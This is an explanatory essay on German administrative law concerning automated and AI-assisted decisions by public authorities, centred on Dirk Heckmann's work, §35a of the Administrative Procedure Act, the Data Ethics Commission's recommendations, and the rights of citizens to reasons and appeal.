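# Dirk Heckmann on AI and automated decisions in public administration

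## Who Dirk Heckmann is and what German law says about automated decisions

Dirk Heckmann is a German professor of public law who holds the Chair of Law and Security in Digital Transformation at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and advises parliaments and governments. Heckmann writes about the digital state, particularly what public authorities may do with software and what they then owe the people affected. German authorities can already issue some binding decisions, such as the notice demanding the broadcasting fee, without any official looking at the individual case. The law therefore has to settle when they may do that, what they must tell the recipient about it, and how the recipient can get a wrong decision overturned.

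Dirk Heckmann has researched digital administration for 25 years, alongside digital education and healthcare, according to *Prof. Dr. Dirk Heckmann* from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), where he sits on the board of directors. In 2020 he founded the TUM Center for Digital Public Services, which is meant to give digital projects in the public interest a secure legal basis. *Dirk Heckmann*, a short biography from the publisher Duncker & Humblot, describes him as the center's head and a part-time judge at the Bavarian Constitutional Court. The state parliament's election notice, *Wahl der nichtberufsrichterlichen Mitglieder und stellvertretenden Mitglieder des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs*, lists him more specifically as a deputy to the members who are not career judges, on the list of the CSU, Bavaria's conservative governing party.

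Heckmann does much of the advisory work with others. Heckmann was a member of the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, which reported in 2019. In 2026 Heckmann, Joanna Klauser and Pascal Bronner wrote an expert statement for the transport committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Heckmann and Klauser also wrote one with Nicolas Ziegler for the Schleswig-Holstein state parliament on a police bill.

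Heckmann's main written work is the *juris PraxisKommentar Internetrecht*. A German legal commentary is a reference book that explains statutes section by section, which lawyers, officials and courts use to look up what a provision means. bidt calls this commentary the standard German work on digitalisation law, though bidt is not a neutral source because Heckmann is its director. Anne Paschke of TU Braunschweig has co-edited it since the seventh edition in 2021.

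Heckmann and Rachut's *Digitale Verwaltung* (2024), the chapter on digital administration in the eighth edition, runs to more than 1,200 numbered paragraphs. Fourteen of them deal with §35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the conditions for decisions without a human decision-maker. A separate part of 24 paragraphs covers AI in public administration, including its potential, its risks and the legal framework. The full text needs a login. The freely available file contains only the table of contents, which shows the topics covered but not the positions Heckmann and Rachut take on them.

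### Administrative acts and how to contest them

Until 1976, the general rules of German administrative procedure were scattered across individual statutes, internal guidelines and court rulings, according to *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976), a short note by the federal interior ministry (BMI). The Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) then put them in one place. The 16 states have their own procedure acts, which mostly repeat the federal text or refer to it.

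The Act centres on the administrative act (Verwaltungsakt), a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case. Section 35 of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1976) defines it as a sovereign measure under public law that regulates an individual case and aims at direct legal effect outside the authority. Tax assessments and building permits are administrative acts. An internal memo is not, because it has no outside effect, and neither is a general regulation, because it settles no individual case.

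A decision that counts as an administrative act takes effect when the authority notifies the recipient, and it stays in effect until someone withdraws or annuls it, even if it is unlawful. It is void from the start only if it has an especially serious and obvious error or one of a few defects that the Act lists. A recipient who doesn't challenge a wrong notice is therefore generally bound by it.

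How much freedom an authority has depends on how the legislature wrote the rule. Most rules have a condition and a consequence. Discretion (Ermessen) concerns the consequence. When the condition is met, the authority can still choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, a building authority that "may" order the removal of an illegal shed can also leave it standing if it has proper reasons. §40 requires the authority to use its discretion for the purpose for which the law granted it and to stay within the legal limits. A margin of assessment (Beurteilungsspielraum) concerns the condition. The authority judges whether the condition is met, and the courts can review that judgment only in part. The usual example is an examiner deciding whether an oral answer was good enough to pass. If the authority has neither kind of freedom, lawyers call the decision bound, meaning that the law determines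 the result once the facts are clear.

A citizen who wants to challenge an administrative act usually starts by filing an objection (Widerspruch) with the administration. The *Code of Administrative Court Procedure*, in Neil Mussett's English translation of the 2019 text, allows one month from notification to do so. The authority corrects its decision if it agrees with the objection; otherwise, the next higher authority normally rules on it. Some cases skip this stage because a statute exempts them or because a supreme federal or state authority issued the act.

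After a failed objection, the citizen has another month to sue in the administrative court. If no objection is required, the month runs from notification of the act. The plaintiff must claim a violation of their own rights. The court annuls an act that is unlawful and violates those rights. If the authority wrongly refused a request, the court can order it to grant the request or decide again. A citizen can also sue if the authority fails, without good reason, to decide on an objection or application within three months.

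When someone objects to an administrative act, the administration checks whether the act was lawful and expedient, so a second official can make a different choice within the same discretion. A court reviews only lawfulness. For a discretionary decision, it checks whether the authority overstepped the limits of its discretion or used its power for the wrong purpose, but it does not replace the authority's preference with its own.

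Two rules on legal remedies matter for the mass notices that authorities like to automate. First, every contestable act in written or electronic form must include a notice of remedies with the remedy, the place to file it and the deadline. If that notice is missing or wrong, the citizen generally has a year instead of a month to contest the act. Second, an objection or lawsuit normally suspends the act, but not for public charges and costs. A person who disputes a fee therefore has to pay first, unless the authority or a court grants a suspension. The authority should grant one when there are serious doubts about lawfulness. The underlying right is effective legal protection, which under Article 19(4) of the German constitution entitles people to have acts of public authority reviewed by a court.

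### What §35a allows

§35a allows an administrative act to be issued entirely by automatic devices only if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A machine issues such a fully automated administrative act without an official deciding the individual case.

Because of the first condition, §35a does not itself allow any procedure to be automated; another rule has to. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, explain that this can be a statute, an ordinance or a by-law, but not an authority's own internal instruction. If the decisions seriously affect fundamental rights, parliament itself has to pass the rule. For example, since June 2020 a clause in the states' broadcasting fee treaty, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, has allowed the regional broadcasters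 to issue fee notices fully automatically. Like §35a, it excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

One practical reason to leave the choice to lawmakers is that once software carries out a procedure, every change in the law requires a change to the program, which can take a while. Ludwigs and Velling read §35a as leaving lawmakers to decide for which procedures such a delay is acceptable.

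The Finance Committee of the Bundestag justified the second condition in 2016 on the grounds that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require an act of human will. Scholars disagree about how far the exclusion extends, for instance when only one lawful choice remains in practice.

An automated decision that violates these conditions can still bind the citizen. In *Germany*, a chapter in a comparative study of automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) report that scholars tend to regard an act without the required legal basis as unlawful but not void. The one-month deadline for challenging an official's unlawful notice would then also apply to a machine's. If the machine decided where the law called for discretion or a margin of assessment, the defect is more serious and the act may be void.

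The debate over whether a machine alone can issue an administrative act is much older than §35a. Large computers entered German offices in the 1950s, and the 1976 Act already had special rules for administrative acts issued "with the aid of automatic devices". Critics, starting with Karl Zeidler in 1959, held that a sovereign measure needs a human will behind it. Hans Peter Bull answered in 1964 that officials supply that will when they decide to hand the procedure over to the machine. Ludwigs and Velling find Bull's answer convincing, and §35a has settled the point for practical purposes by expressly recognising fully automated acts.

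The rule on automated decisions in general administration was added to a tax reform. The federal government's bill of December 2015 to modernise tax procedure covered only automated decisions by the tax offices. In May 2016 the Finance Committee proposed matching rules for general administration and social benefits, to keep the three branches of procedural law consistent. All three rules came into force on 1 January 2017 and were meant to speed up procedures and lower costs. The same reform added a sentence to §24(1) requiring an authority that uses automatic devices to take account of relevant facts from the citizen that the automated procedure would not pick up.

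The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to tax assessments or social benefits, which have parallel rules in §155(4) of the Tax Code (Abgabenordnung) and §31a of Book X of the Social Code (SGB X). These rules are more permissive because they authorise full automation without a further legal provision, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A tax office can therefore already automate such decisions, while a building authority would have to wait until a legal provision allowed it.

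Ludwigs and Velling counted seven states that have copied §35a into their own law and six more that apply the federal text by reference. Bavaria, where Heckmann works, has its own rule in its Digital Act of 2022, whose wording does not exclude discretionary decisions.

### Decision support, full automation and learning systems

§35a governs only fully automated administrative acts. Decision support is software that prepares or recommends a decision for an official to make. In hiring, for example, it can sort applications before a human reads them and chooses. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German law places few restrictions on decision support. Authorities have used it widely, while fully automated acts, such as the everyday broadcasting fee notice, remain rare.

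Ludwigs and Velling distinguish partial from full automation by who establishes the facts. In partial automation, officials establish them and the machine applies the rule, while in full automation the machine also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. A decision still counts as fully automated if an official intervenes without changing its content, for example by correcting an address. It no longer does if an official takes out a case for review and the review changes the outcome in a way that the program cannot incorporate.

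This test is clear on paper, but people tend to trust a computer's recommendation more than they should. An official who approves every suggestion no longer exercises the discretion that the law assigns to officials. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in the private sector in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits, in principle, significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that the score itself counts as such a decision if it largely determines whether a bank refuses credit, even though the bank formally decides. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer welcome the intention but report a commentator's objection that the person affected may end up with weaker protection, because it is easy to establish whether a human took part but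 hard to prove how much the human relied on the machine.

Whether a system learns is separate from whether it makes decisions. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance. Traffic lights are an example. Their signals bind every driver who reaches them, and German law treats these signals as general orders, a kind of administrative act. A learning system derives its behaviour from data, so its results can differ from what its makers expected, and it is much harder to retrace how it reached them. The Schleswig-Holstein Integration Office has a learning chatbot that answers questions about what the authorities are responsible for but makes no decisions.

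German legal writing does not always distinguish rule-based systems from learning systems. Ludwigs and Velling count both as "weak" AI, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone which kind an author means. In 2023 they wrote that learning systems were not yet being used for administrative decisions, and in 2026 Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found that authorities still used mainly rule-based software in their decision-making. §35a refers only to "automatic devices" and does not distinguish between the two.

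## Which decisions a machine may take

§35a limits automated decisions by the kind of decision, allowing a machine to decide only where the law leaves the authority no freedom. A legislature could also base the limit on the kind of software, or on how much the official using the software really decides. German lawyers disagree about which of these approaches protects citizens best.

Heckmann's own answer on §35a is behind the commentary's login, but the chapter's headings show which related topics it covers. Heckmann and Rachut list full digitalisation among the central aspects of future e-government, with infrastructure, interfaces and standards as its preconditions. Under the legal framework, the headings include experimental clauses and whether legal rules are fit for digital use.

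Both entries relate to §35a. A rule is fit for digital use if software can check its conditions against data, as it can with "income below €20,000" but not with "for good cause". The more such rules a legislature writes, the more decisions a machine may take under §35a as it stands. An experimental clause lets an authority temporarily depart from the usual rules to try out a new procedure. It is unclear from the headings whether Heckmann wants more such rules or clauses, or would keep the ban on automating discretion. The arguments below are other people's, and Heckmann may or may not share them.

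### A fee notice and a café permit

The broadcasting fee notice meets both conditions of §35a. It meets the first because the states' treaty permits automation. It meets the second because the treaty sets one fixed fee per dwelling, so the broadcaster has nothing left to choose once it is clear that someone lives there and owes money for certain months. Christian Djeffal gives resident parking permits as another example of a decision that authorities can already automate completely, in his chapter in Kohtamäki and Peuker (2023), *Die Digitalisierung der öffentlichen Verwaltung*.

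For a café owner to put ten tables on the pavement, German road law generally requires a permit and leaves the decision to the authority's discretion. If the state passed a rule allowing software to issue such permits, the first condition would be met. The software could check whether the form is complete and measure on a plan how much room the tables leave for pedestrians. But the authority could still lawfully allow ten tables, allow six, or refuse because the pavement is crowded on market days. Because of this discretion, the permit would fail the second condition, and the software would not be allowed to issue it.

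The legislature could make automation possible by removing the authority's discretion. If the law required a permit for every café that leaves two metres of pavement clear, the decision would be bound and a machine could take it. But the authority could not refuse a permit outside a home for blind people unless the legislature had foreseen that case.

If the software drafts a permit for six tables and an official signs it, §35a and its two conditions no longer apply, because a human has issued the act. The official must still exercise discretion. Signing without considering any alternative is a legal error for which a court can annul the decision. But the letter to the café owner looks the same whether the official thought about the decision for an hour or clicked "approve" after two seconds.

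### Whether a learning system may apply the law

One objection is that learning systems should not make legal decisions at all, even bound ones. In a democracy, public power has to be traceable to the people. Voters elect a parliament, parliament passes laws and holds ministers to account, and ministers instruct officials. Rule-based software fits into this chain because people wrote its rules and officials can read them before they approve the program. Bull's defence of automated decisions relied on that approval. With a learning system, officials approve software whose decision rules nobody wrote and perhaps nobody can state, so they never decided on the rule by which it rejects an application. Zeidler had earlier raised what is in effect the same objection to a different technology.

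This objection is weaker than it seems for bound decisions, because the law prescribes one correct result and a court can compare the notice with the law without understanding how the software produced it. Where the authority has discretion, there is no single correct result, so the reasons matter much more, and a system that cannot give its real reasons is a serious problem.

Developers can also split the work, so that a learning system reads the documents and written rules decide the case. This formally meets the objection, but a reading error can still determine the outcome. If the software misreads a bank statement, for example, the applicant can be wrongly refused even though the rule is legitimate.

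A bill in Hesse's state parliament, the *Hessisches KI-Verwaltungsgesetz*, took a more permissive view. It starts from the finding that the police, the tax administration and researchers already use AI, not always under democratic control, and that technology has clearly overtaken regulation. It aims to give authorities legal certainty and encourage them to use AI. The lawyer David Wagner summarises its rules in *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), slides from Germany's National E-Government Competence Centre (NEGZ). The bill permits fully automated decisions by AI, but allows discretionary ones only where the authority has a settled practice. For AI that only prepares decisions, it requires a plausibility check, and for high-risk systems and profiling it also requires reasons.

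A good argument for the exception for settled practice is that much discretion is routine. If a city has for years allowed tables wherever two metres stay clear, the principle of equal treatment already obliges its officials to decide the next ordinary case the same way. Software that applies this practice takes little freedom from anyone, and may well apply it more evenly than a dozen officials would.

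Unusual cases are harder because the official has to notice that the usual answer doesn't fit, and a system trained on past cases has seen few such exceptions. In the 2018 report *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, Djeffal describes this as a general weakness of AI, which can lack a sense of context in cases it wasn't trained for.

Schleswig-Holstein has a law on the use of such systems, the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz, which Heckmann and Rachut discuss at greater length than §35a. According to NEGZ, authorities must classify each system as an assistant, a delegate or an autonomous decision-maker. A human has to take over if the case has special circumstances, if the technology fails, or if a formally correct result defeats the purpose of the procedure. Authorities must also be able to switch the system off. These safeguards are sensible, but the first works only if somebody notices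 the special circumstances. If the software sorts the cases, no human sees the exceptions it misses.

So the permissive reading is convincing for settled practice only if the authority can show that its system finds the unusual cases. A right to human review would also help, since applicants often know best what is unusual about their situation.

### Decision support and experimental clauses

Djeffal mainly criticizes §35a for covering too little of what software does in public offices. Djeffal wants lawmakers to regulate decision support, physical actions such as those of a self-driving bus, and how authorities keep data, instead of concentrating on fully automated administrative acts.

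In an answer to members of the Bundestag, the German federal government listed 78 uses of AI in its own administration. According to Djeffal's chapter in Kohtamäki and Peuker, only about 10% aimed at full automation. Most of the uses assisted officials or automated part of a process, and the main purpose was to detect risks.

Tax offices, for example, use software to predict which returns are worth checking. Selecting a return is not an administrative act, so §35a does not apply. Yet the selection determines whose receipts an official examines. If the software selects one group of taxpayers too often, the harm occurs before anyone issues a decision.

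Djeffal also recommends adding design principles to §35a, so that authorities know what an automated procedure has to look like. The section currently specifies only when they may use one. The more radical proposal is to create general and specific experimental clauses, which could replace §35a. Authorities would try out systems within a secure legal framework, build the legal requirements into the software from the start, and report what they learned to the legislature. Djeffal's reason is that only practical experience can show whether an authority should introduce a system and how to design it.

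That is persuasive for a chatbot or for software that sorts the post. It is much less persuasive for decisions about people's money or residence, because a family that loses its housing benefit in an experiment still goes without the money. A broad experimental clause would also weaken the first condition of §35a, under which lawmakers choose the procedures one by one. A clause could respect that condition if it named the procedure, set an end date and left the binding decision to an official during the trial. Authorities would then be testing decision support, which they may already use, but the clause would add a duty to measure and publish the results.

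### When officials approve what the machine proposes

The ban on automating discretion rests on the assumption that humans control any decision an official takes. But an official might handle sixty applications a day, each with a software-drafted decision that is nearly always right. Checking a draft properly takes almost as long as writing one, and nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with the software. After a few weeks, the official may be signing drafts without properly checking them, so that the software is in effect making the decisions.

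§35a does not settle this, since its only test is whether the machine issued the act alone. Under European data protection law, it has also mattered since the Schufa ruling whether the machine's output largely determined the later decision. NEGZ argues that, for public authorities, this means that the closer AI comes to the issuing of an administrative act, the more likely its output is to steer the decision. The slides place archiving at the harmless end and the search for precedents in the middle. They group a complete draft of a notice, or a complete examination of how to use discretion, with the fully automated administrative act.

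The café permit could therefore count as a human decision under §35a and as a solely automated one under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Because an official signed it, the conditions of German procedural law would not apply, but the European prohibition would. The authority would then need another legal basis, usually a law that permits the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards for the person affected.

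The slides explain how a language model calculates probabilities for the next word, but then go too far by classing the outputs of such models in general as automated decisions. Schufa's score was the probability that a particular person would pay, whereas a next-word probability is not an estimate about a person. Whether a draft counts as a decision should depend on what officials do with it.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that estimates job seekers' chances on the labour market. Austria's Federal Administrative Court classed it as an assistance system rather than solely automated decision-making. According to the slides, advisers had to talk to each job seeker, treat the score as a second opinion, discuss it with the person and record any disagreement. They also received training against bias, and the service monitored whether they routinely adopted the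 scores.

The monitoring is the most useful of these precautions because it shows what officials do, but its results can be hard to interpret. If officials accept 98% of proposals, they may have stopped thinking, or the proposals may be good. An authority could tell the difference by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into the test cases and counting how many the officials catch.

Without evidence of that kind, the ban on automating discretion gives citizens limited protection. It guarantees that an official at a named authority is responsible for considering the case, and a court has a reason to annul the decision if that official demonstrably didn't. But the citizen rarely sees how the official worked, and the ban doesn't stop an authority from giving its officials so many cases that approval is the only realistic option. Wagner notes that authorities can show only with great effort that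 their measures against this bias work, and a citizen who has only the notice is in a much worse position.

### AI agents in German authorities

An AI agent makes this harder to judge because it takes several steps before an official sees anything. It can decide which documents to request, which register to search and which facts to put in the summary. §35a does not cover these steps because none of them is an administrative act, but together they can determine the information on which the official bases the decision.

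bidt lists two lectures by Heckmann on the subject. One is called "KI-Agenten für die öffentliche Verwaltung: Eine kafkaeske Entwicklung?" (AI agents for public administration: a Kafkaesque development?). "Kafkaesque" usually refers to people at the mercy of a procedure that nobody can explain to them. The other is about agents and legal technology, and how much human involvement a legal procedure needs. Only the titles are public, so Heckmann's answers are unknown. bidt assigns both lectures to its AFFAIRE project, but the project description, *Legal uncertainty through generative AI*, deals with university exams and does not mention public administration.

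The use of AI agents in German offices is better documented. From March to May 2026, the federal digital ministry (BMDS) had 19 municipalities test products from nine start-ups in 20 pilot projects. *Agentic AI Hub*, a project page by DigitalService, the federal body that helped select the pilots, describes the aim as handing routine tasks to autonomous systems that review requests, analyse documents and prepare proposals for decisions. This is decision support, and BMDS's final report, *Deutschland kann KI*, confirms that no AI decided a case autonomously or issued a notice. Officials checked the results and made the final decisions.

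In this programme, "agent" covers very different things. Bielefeld tried two tools that write meeting minutes. Seven municipalities used software that draws diagrams of their internal procedures, without any sensitive data about citizens. BMDS puts the minute-writing tools on the lowest of three levels, as assistants that only react to an input. Systems on the middle level plan their own intermediate steps within fixed limits. Systems on the top level use other software independently, correct their own errors and pursue broader goals.

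Some pilots came much closer to decisions about individuals. In the Neckar-Odenwald district, a top-level system helped the authority answer people who asked what data it held about them. Replies had taken two to four weeks, and with the system they took a day at most. In Nettetal, an online service for housing benefit combined fixed rules with AI and still required two people to check each case. Only 18 of its 180 visitors submitted a complete digital application, so the pilot shows little about decisions on a large scale.

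Another tool guided people through applications for help with the cost of care. The time officials spent on the documents fell from 260 to 180 minutes per application, and the total time fell from 85 to 47 days. BMDS gives the same figures for every location, which suggests they are more likely to be pooled than measured separately. The time savings also don't show whether the decisions were right.

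The district of Borken measured accuracy, again on applications for care. A system there separated, named and classified the documents with 76.7% accuracy, and reached 60% on the harder task of examining the applicant's assets. The target had been more than 90%. Processing nevertheless became 20% faster overall, at a cost of about one dollar for a 75-page application. BMDS blames the volume of data and the short trial for the low accuracy, and newer models may well do better. But better accuracy wouldn't remove the problem of approval, because an official who finds an error in only one file in a hundred may stop looking for them.

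BMDS recognises the danger and calls for training against "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without thinking. In its chapter on public relations, it also says its communication strategy defused concerns about this bias raised by media such as netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights. The report gives figures on user satisfaction, time saved and press coverage, but not on how often officials changed or rejected the software's proposals.

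## What citizens must be told and how they can appeal

A citizen who receives a wrong notice usually has a month to work out what went wrong and object. An official may have misread a document, a program may have applied an outdated rule, or a learning system may have treated a harmless detail as a warning sign. German law has no single rule on how much of this the authority must reveal. Its duties come from several articles of the constitution and from procedural rules, some of which date from 1976.

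### Limits in the constitution

In *Transparentes Regierungshandeln*, an essay on open government data from his time at the University of Passau, Heckmann argues that the people can only be sovereign if citizens know which decisions the state takes and why. He therefore regards transparency as a constitutional principle. The essay does not apply this principle to automated decisions, but it seems to cover them too, since a notice without reasons leaves the recipient equally uninformed whether a person or a machine produced it.

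Article 1 protects human dignity, which forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. The *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission* (2019), the joint report of the Data Ethics Commission's 16 members, concludes that dignity rules out measuring a person's whole life digitally, or degrading people through deception, manipulation or exclusion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that Bremen's state constitution of 1947 contains the sentence "Man outranks technology and machines". None of this bans machine decisions as such, and calculating a fixed fee by computer degrades nobody. An authority would come much closer to violating applicants' dignity if it reduced them to a score and gave them no chance to dispute it.

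Article 3 requires equal treatment, which in one respect favors software, because a program applies the same rule to everyone. But a system that learns from old decisions can adopt a pattern that disadvantages a group. The Data Ethics Commission wants decision patterns to be free of systematic distortions and considers extending anti-discrimination law to automated decisions. A rejected applicant can hardly detect such a distortion, because the notice covers only their own case. Comparing error rates between groups reveals it, and the commission wants operators to include this comparison in a published risk assessment.

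Article 20(3) binds the administration to the law. Every program that applies a statute contains somebody's reading of that statute, and if the reading is wrong, so is every notice based on it. An authority must therefore be able to show that its software follows the law in force. Galetta and Hofmann (2024) conclude that AI decisions must meet the basic principles of public law, especially the need for a legal basis and the duty to give reasons. They leave open whether these principles have to take account of how AI works. Taking AI into account seems acceptable when judging the form of the reasons, such as the use of standard paragraphs, but not when judging whether the result is lawful.

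The right to control one's personal data requires a legal basis for using them and a way to correct mistakes. Heckmann's essay touches on this right when it discusses the danger that someone could combine anonymous geographical data with land registers and average incomes to judge people's creditworthiness. He wants the state to rule out such profiling before it releases the data. His concern there is what others do with public data, whereas the commission addressed profiling by the operators of algorithmic systems. It demanded that people be able to learn the logic of a profile even if no decision follows from it.

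Ludwigs and Velling point out that algorithmic processing makes it considerably harder for courts, and for citizens who inspect their files, to access the content of a decision. Learning systems make this problem worse. The guarantee of effective legal protection in Article 19(4) would mean little if a court had to accept the machine's output because nobody could check it.

### What the Data Ethics Commission recommended

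The commission's recommendations are a joint text, and the report does not record who proposed or opposed what. Heckmann's essay doesn't discuss them. The recommendations show what he was prepared to support as a member, but not which parts he would defend on his own.

The Data Ethics Commission ranks algorithmic systems by their potential for harm, which combines how likely damage is with how serious it would be. Seriousness includes the number of people affected, and a decision that is hard to reverse counts for more. The requirements grow with each level:

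| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | little or none | no special rules |
| 2 | some | measures such as a published risk assessment, later checks and rights to information |
| 3 | regular or clear | possibly also approval before use |
| 4 | considerable | stricter duties, up to publishing the factors and their weights, and live access for the regulator |
| 5 | unacceptable | full or partial ban |

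The commission classes use by the state as particularly sensitive in general and requires at least a comprehensive risk assessment. Even a simple fee program would therefore need one.

The commission considers people and software together. It distinguishes decisions that officials base partly on computed information, decisions in which software narrows the official's real freedom to decide, and decisions that take effect with no human involved. It wants safeguards for all of them, because software that steers an official can affect people almost as much as software that decides alone. This approach handles the case of an official who approves every draft the software produces better than §35a does.

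Operators of algorithmic systems at level 2 or above would have to disclose when and to what extent they use them. People affected would have a right to information about the system's logic and, in certain areas, to an understandable, relevant and specific explanation of the decision in their own case. Journalists and researchers could also get access in some sectors. For state systems at level 4, the commission considers a right of access for anyone, with no need to give a reason. Heckmann describes the same reversal in Germany's freedom of information laws, under which citizens can request a document without giving a reason and the authority must justify withholding it.

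The commission would bar algorithmic systems from lawmaking and court judgments, except for marginal tasks. It wants more automation in public administration, particularly where the state provides benefits and services, and calls §35a too narrow. It says lawmakers should develop the section cautiously and add sufficient protection for citizens. Heckmann has therefore at least co-signed a call to widen §35a, though the text does not specify whether that should include discretionary decisions.

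The commission insists that decisions remain transparent and that authorities can justify them. The duty to give reasons in each case may rule out very complex systems. The commission also has ethical doubts about enforcing every rule automatically, and wants systems designed so that a human can normally override enforcement in a particular case. In its recommendation, the commission doesn't specify how complex a system can be before authorities can no longer justify its decisions. This matters most for benefits, where the commission sees great potential for these systems and where a wrong refusal can leave someone without rent money.

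### Hearing, reasons and facts the machine misses

Before an authority interferes with someone's rights, it normally has to hear that person. A written administrative act must also state the main facts and legal grounds. For acts issued "with the aid of automatic devices", the 1976 Act lets the authority skip the hearing and leave out the reasons if the circumstances don't require them. Such notices also need no signature or official's name.

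Ludwigs and Velling trace these exceptions mainly to the limited storage of early computers, an argument they no longer accept. They think authorities may still use the exceptions, even for fully automated acts. Nadja Braun Binder, whom they cite, disagrees about fully automated acts. The legal question is whether a machine that does everything still merely gives "aid".

They justify skipping the hearing by citing §24(1), which requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the citizen that the automated procedure would miss. Suppose a student receives a broadcasting fee notice although a flatmate already pays for the flat, and the student has written to the broadcaster to say so. A program that only compares names and addresses may overlook this. Someone has to read the letter and, if it affects the result, take the case out of the automated procedure.

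In tax law, taxpayers can ask for this in a special section of the tax return, where they explain why an official should look at their case. Officials also check returns that the risk software flags or that they select at random. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that general administrative law and social law don't prescribe such a route, which they attribute to the great variety of procedures. Without one, the student may not know where to send the letter.

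§24 is therefore a weak substitute for a hearing. In a hearing, people learn what the authority intends to do and which facts it relies on, so they can correct those facts. The duty in §24 to consider what citizens submit mainly protects those who already know what is relevant.

The exception from the duty to give reasons is easier to defend for simple notices. Ludwigs and Velling argue that it hardly matters any more, because automated acts usually fall under other exceptions. An authority need not give reasons if it simply grants a request, or if the recipient can readily see how it views the facts and the law. Ulrich Stelkens, who wrote a leading commentary, goes further and calls the special exception for automated acts "dead law".

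With a learning system, the recipient generally can't see why it produced a given result. A refusal based on such a system would therefore not qualify for the exception, which applies only when the circumstances don't call for reasons. Frederik von Harbou, cited by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, considers reasons especially useful for automated decisions because they counteract opacity. Leaving out reasons is justified when the decision is self-explanatory, whether or not a computer printed it. Lawmakers could thus keep the 1976 rule for notices whose content is obvious and expressly exclude learning systems.

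### What it takes to win an appeal

Calls for "transparency" often fail to distinguish between telling citizens that a machine was used, giving them reasons for the individual decision, and giving them access to the system's logic. Sometimes they also include review by a human. These measures help citizens in very different ways.

Being told that a decision was automated rarely wins a citizen's case by itself, because courts annul automated decisions only if they are unlawful. But it can help the citizen find a legal defect. Ludwigs and Velling consider a note that the act was issued automatically both necessary and sufficient to replace the missing signature. With that note, the student could check whether any legal provision allowed the automation.

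Even a missing legal basis may not be enough to overturn a decision. In December 2021 the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia considered this argument against a broadcasting fee notice and had no serious doubts that the later decision on the objection had cured any such defect. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer disagree and argue that the authority would have to start a new procedure and issue a new act. But under §46 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a citizen cannot have an act annulled merely for a procedural error that clearly did not influence the result. In a bound decision, the result would often have been the same.

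A citizen has a much better chance on appeal if the law required discretion. A machine that decided alone exercised none, and Ludwigs and Velling regard that defect as incurable. In such cases, learning that no official was involved can determine the outcome of the appeal.

The student most needs to know the reasons for the decision. The broadcaster should name the flat and the months and explain that it found no other payer. The student can then send the flatmate's payment record, which settles the case without anyone examining the software. Missing reasons are seldom enough to win a case, because the authority can still supply them during the court proceedings. But without them, the student spends the month guessing and may give up.

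Access to the logic matters when a computed estimate replaces a fact. If an authority refuses emergency aid because a system rates the application as probably fraudulent, the applicant has to challenge the rating. To do that, the applicant would need to know what data was used, which version of the system produced the rating, and how often it wrongly accuses honest people in similar circumstances. Source code would be of little use. The Act already entitles people to see the files they need to defend their legal interests, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think this rule needs updating for digital procedures.

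An objection can bring in a human, but not in every procedure. The review of an objection covers whether the act was expedient, and Mario Martini, who also sat on the Data Ethics Commission, and David Nink argue that a machine is not permitted to judge this. Stelkens wants to strengthen the objection procedure for fully automated acts. According to NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), the Hesse bill would add a special complaint about AI, modelled on Schleswig-Holstein's.

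Citizens who go to court can count on a human judge. Guckelberger explains in *E-Government* (2019) that the guarantees of a lawful judge, judicial independence and the right to be heard limit automation more tightly in court than in the administration. A reviewer in the administration is useful only if they have access to the original documents and the power to change the result. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary will probably repeat its mistake.

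For most citizens, good reasons for the decision and a competent reviewer matter more than access to the algorithm. But when a decision relies on an estimate, or when discrimination is suspected, even a careful reviewer needs to know how the system performs across many cases.

### Objections to disclosure and human review

Officials' reasoning is also opaque, because nobody can observe it directly and their written reasons may be a tidied-up account composed after the decision. Heckmann points out that the law keeps some deliberations and drafts private because people speak less freely when the public is watching. Demanding more insight into software than into officials' reasoning would seem unfair.

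For bound decisions, this objection is largely right, since a court can check the result against the law no matter who wrote the reasons. For discretionary decisions, the authority's real reasons matter. An official can answer questions about them, but a language model can write plausible reasons that played no part in the result. Publishing how a program works also doesn't stop anyone from speaking freely. Heckmann's concern for staff applies to records of how often individual officials overrule the software, which he would presumably not want published by name. An authority could publish the figures for whole departments instead.

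Disclosure can also help people avoid checks. If tax offices announced that they never check expense claims below a certain amount, many taxpayers would soon claim just under it. This is why tax offices keep the criteria of their risk software confidential. But this reason for secrecy applies only to choosing whom to check. The conditions for a benefit or a tax deduction are already public, and people who know them are supposed to adjust to them.

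AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* calls for a mandatory public register showing each system's purpose, underlying model, developers and impact assessment. Information that must stay confidential should be disclosed to a suitable oversight body instead. An oversight body can find a biased criterion without revealing it to tax evaders. This protects taxpayers in general, but a person harmed by the criterion can't use it in an appeal unless the court also sees it.

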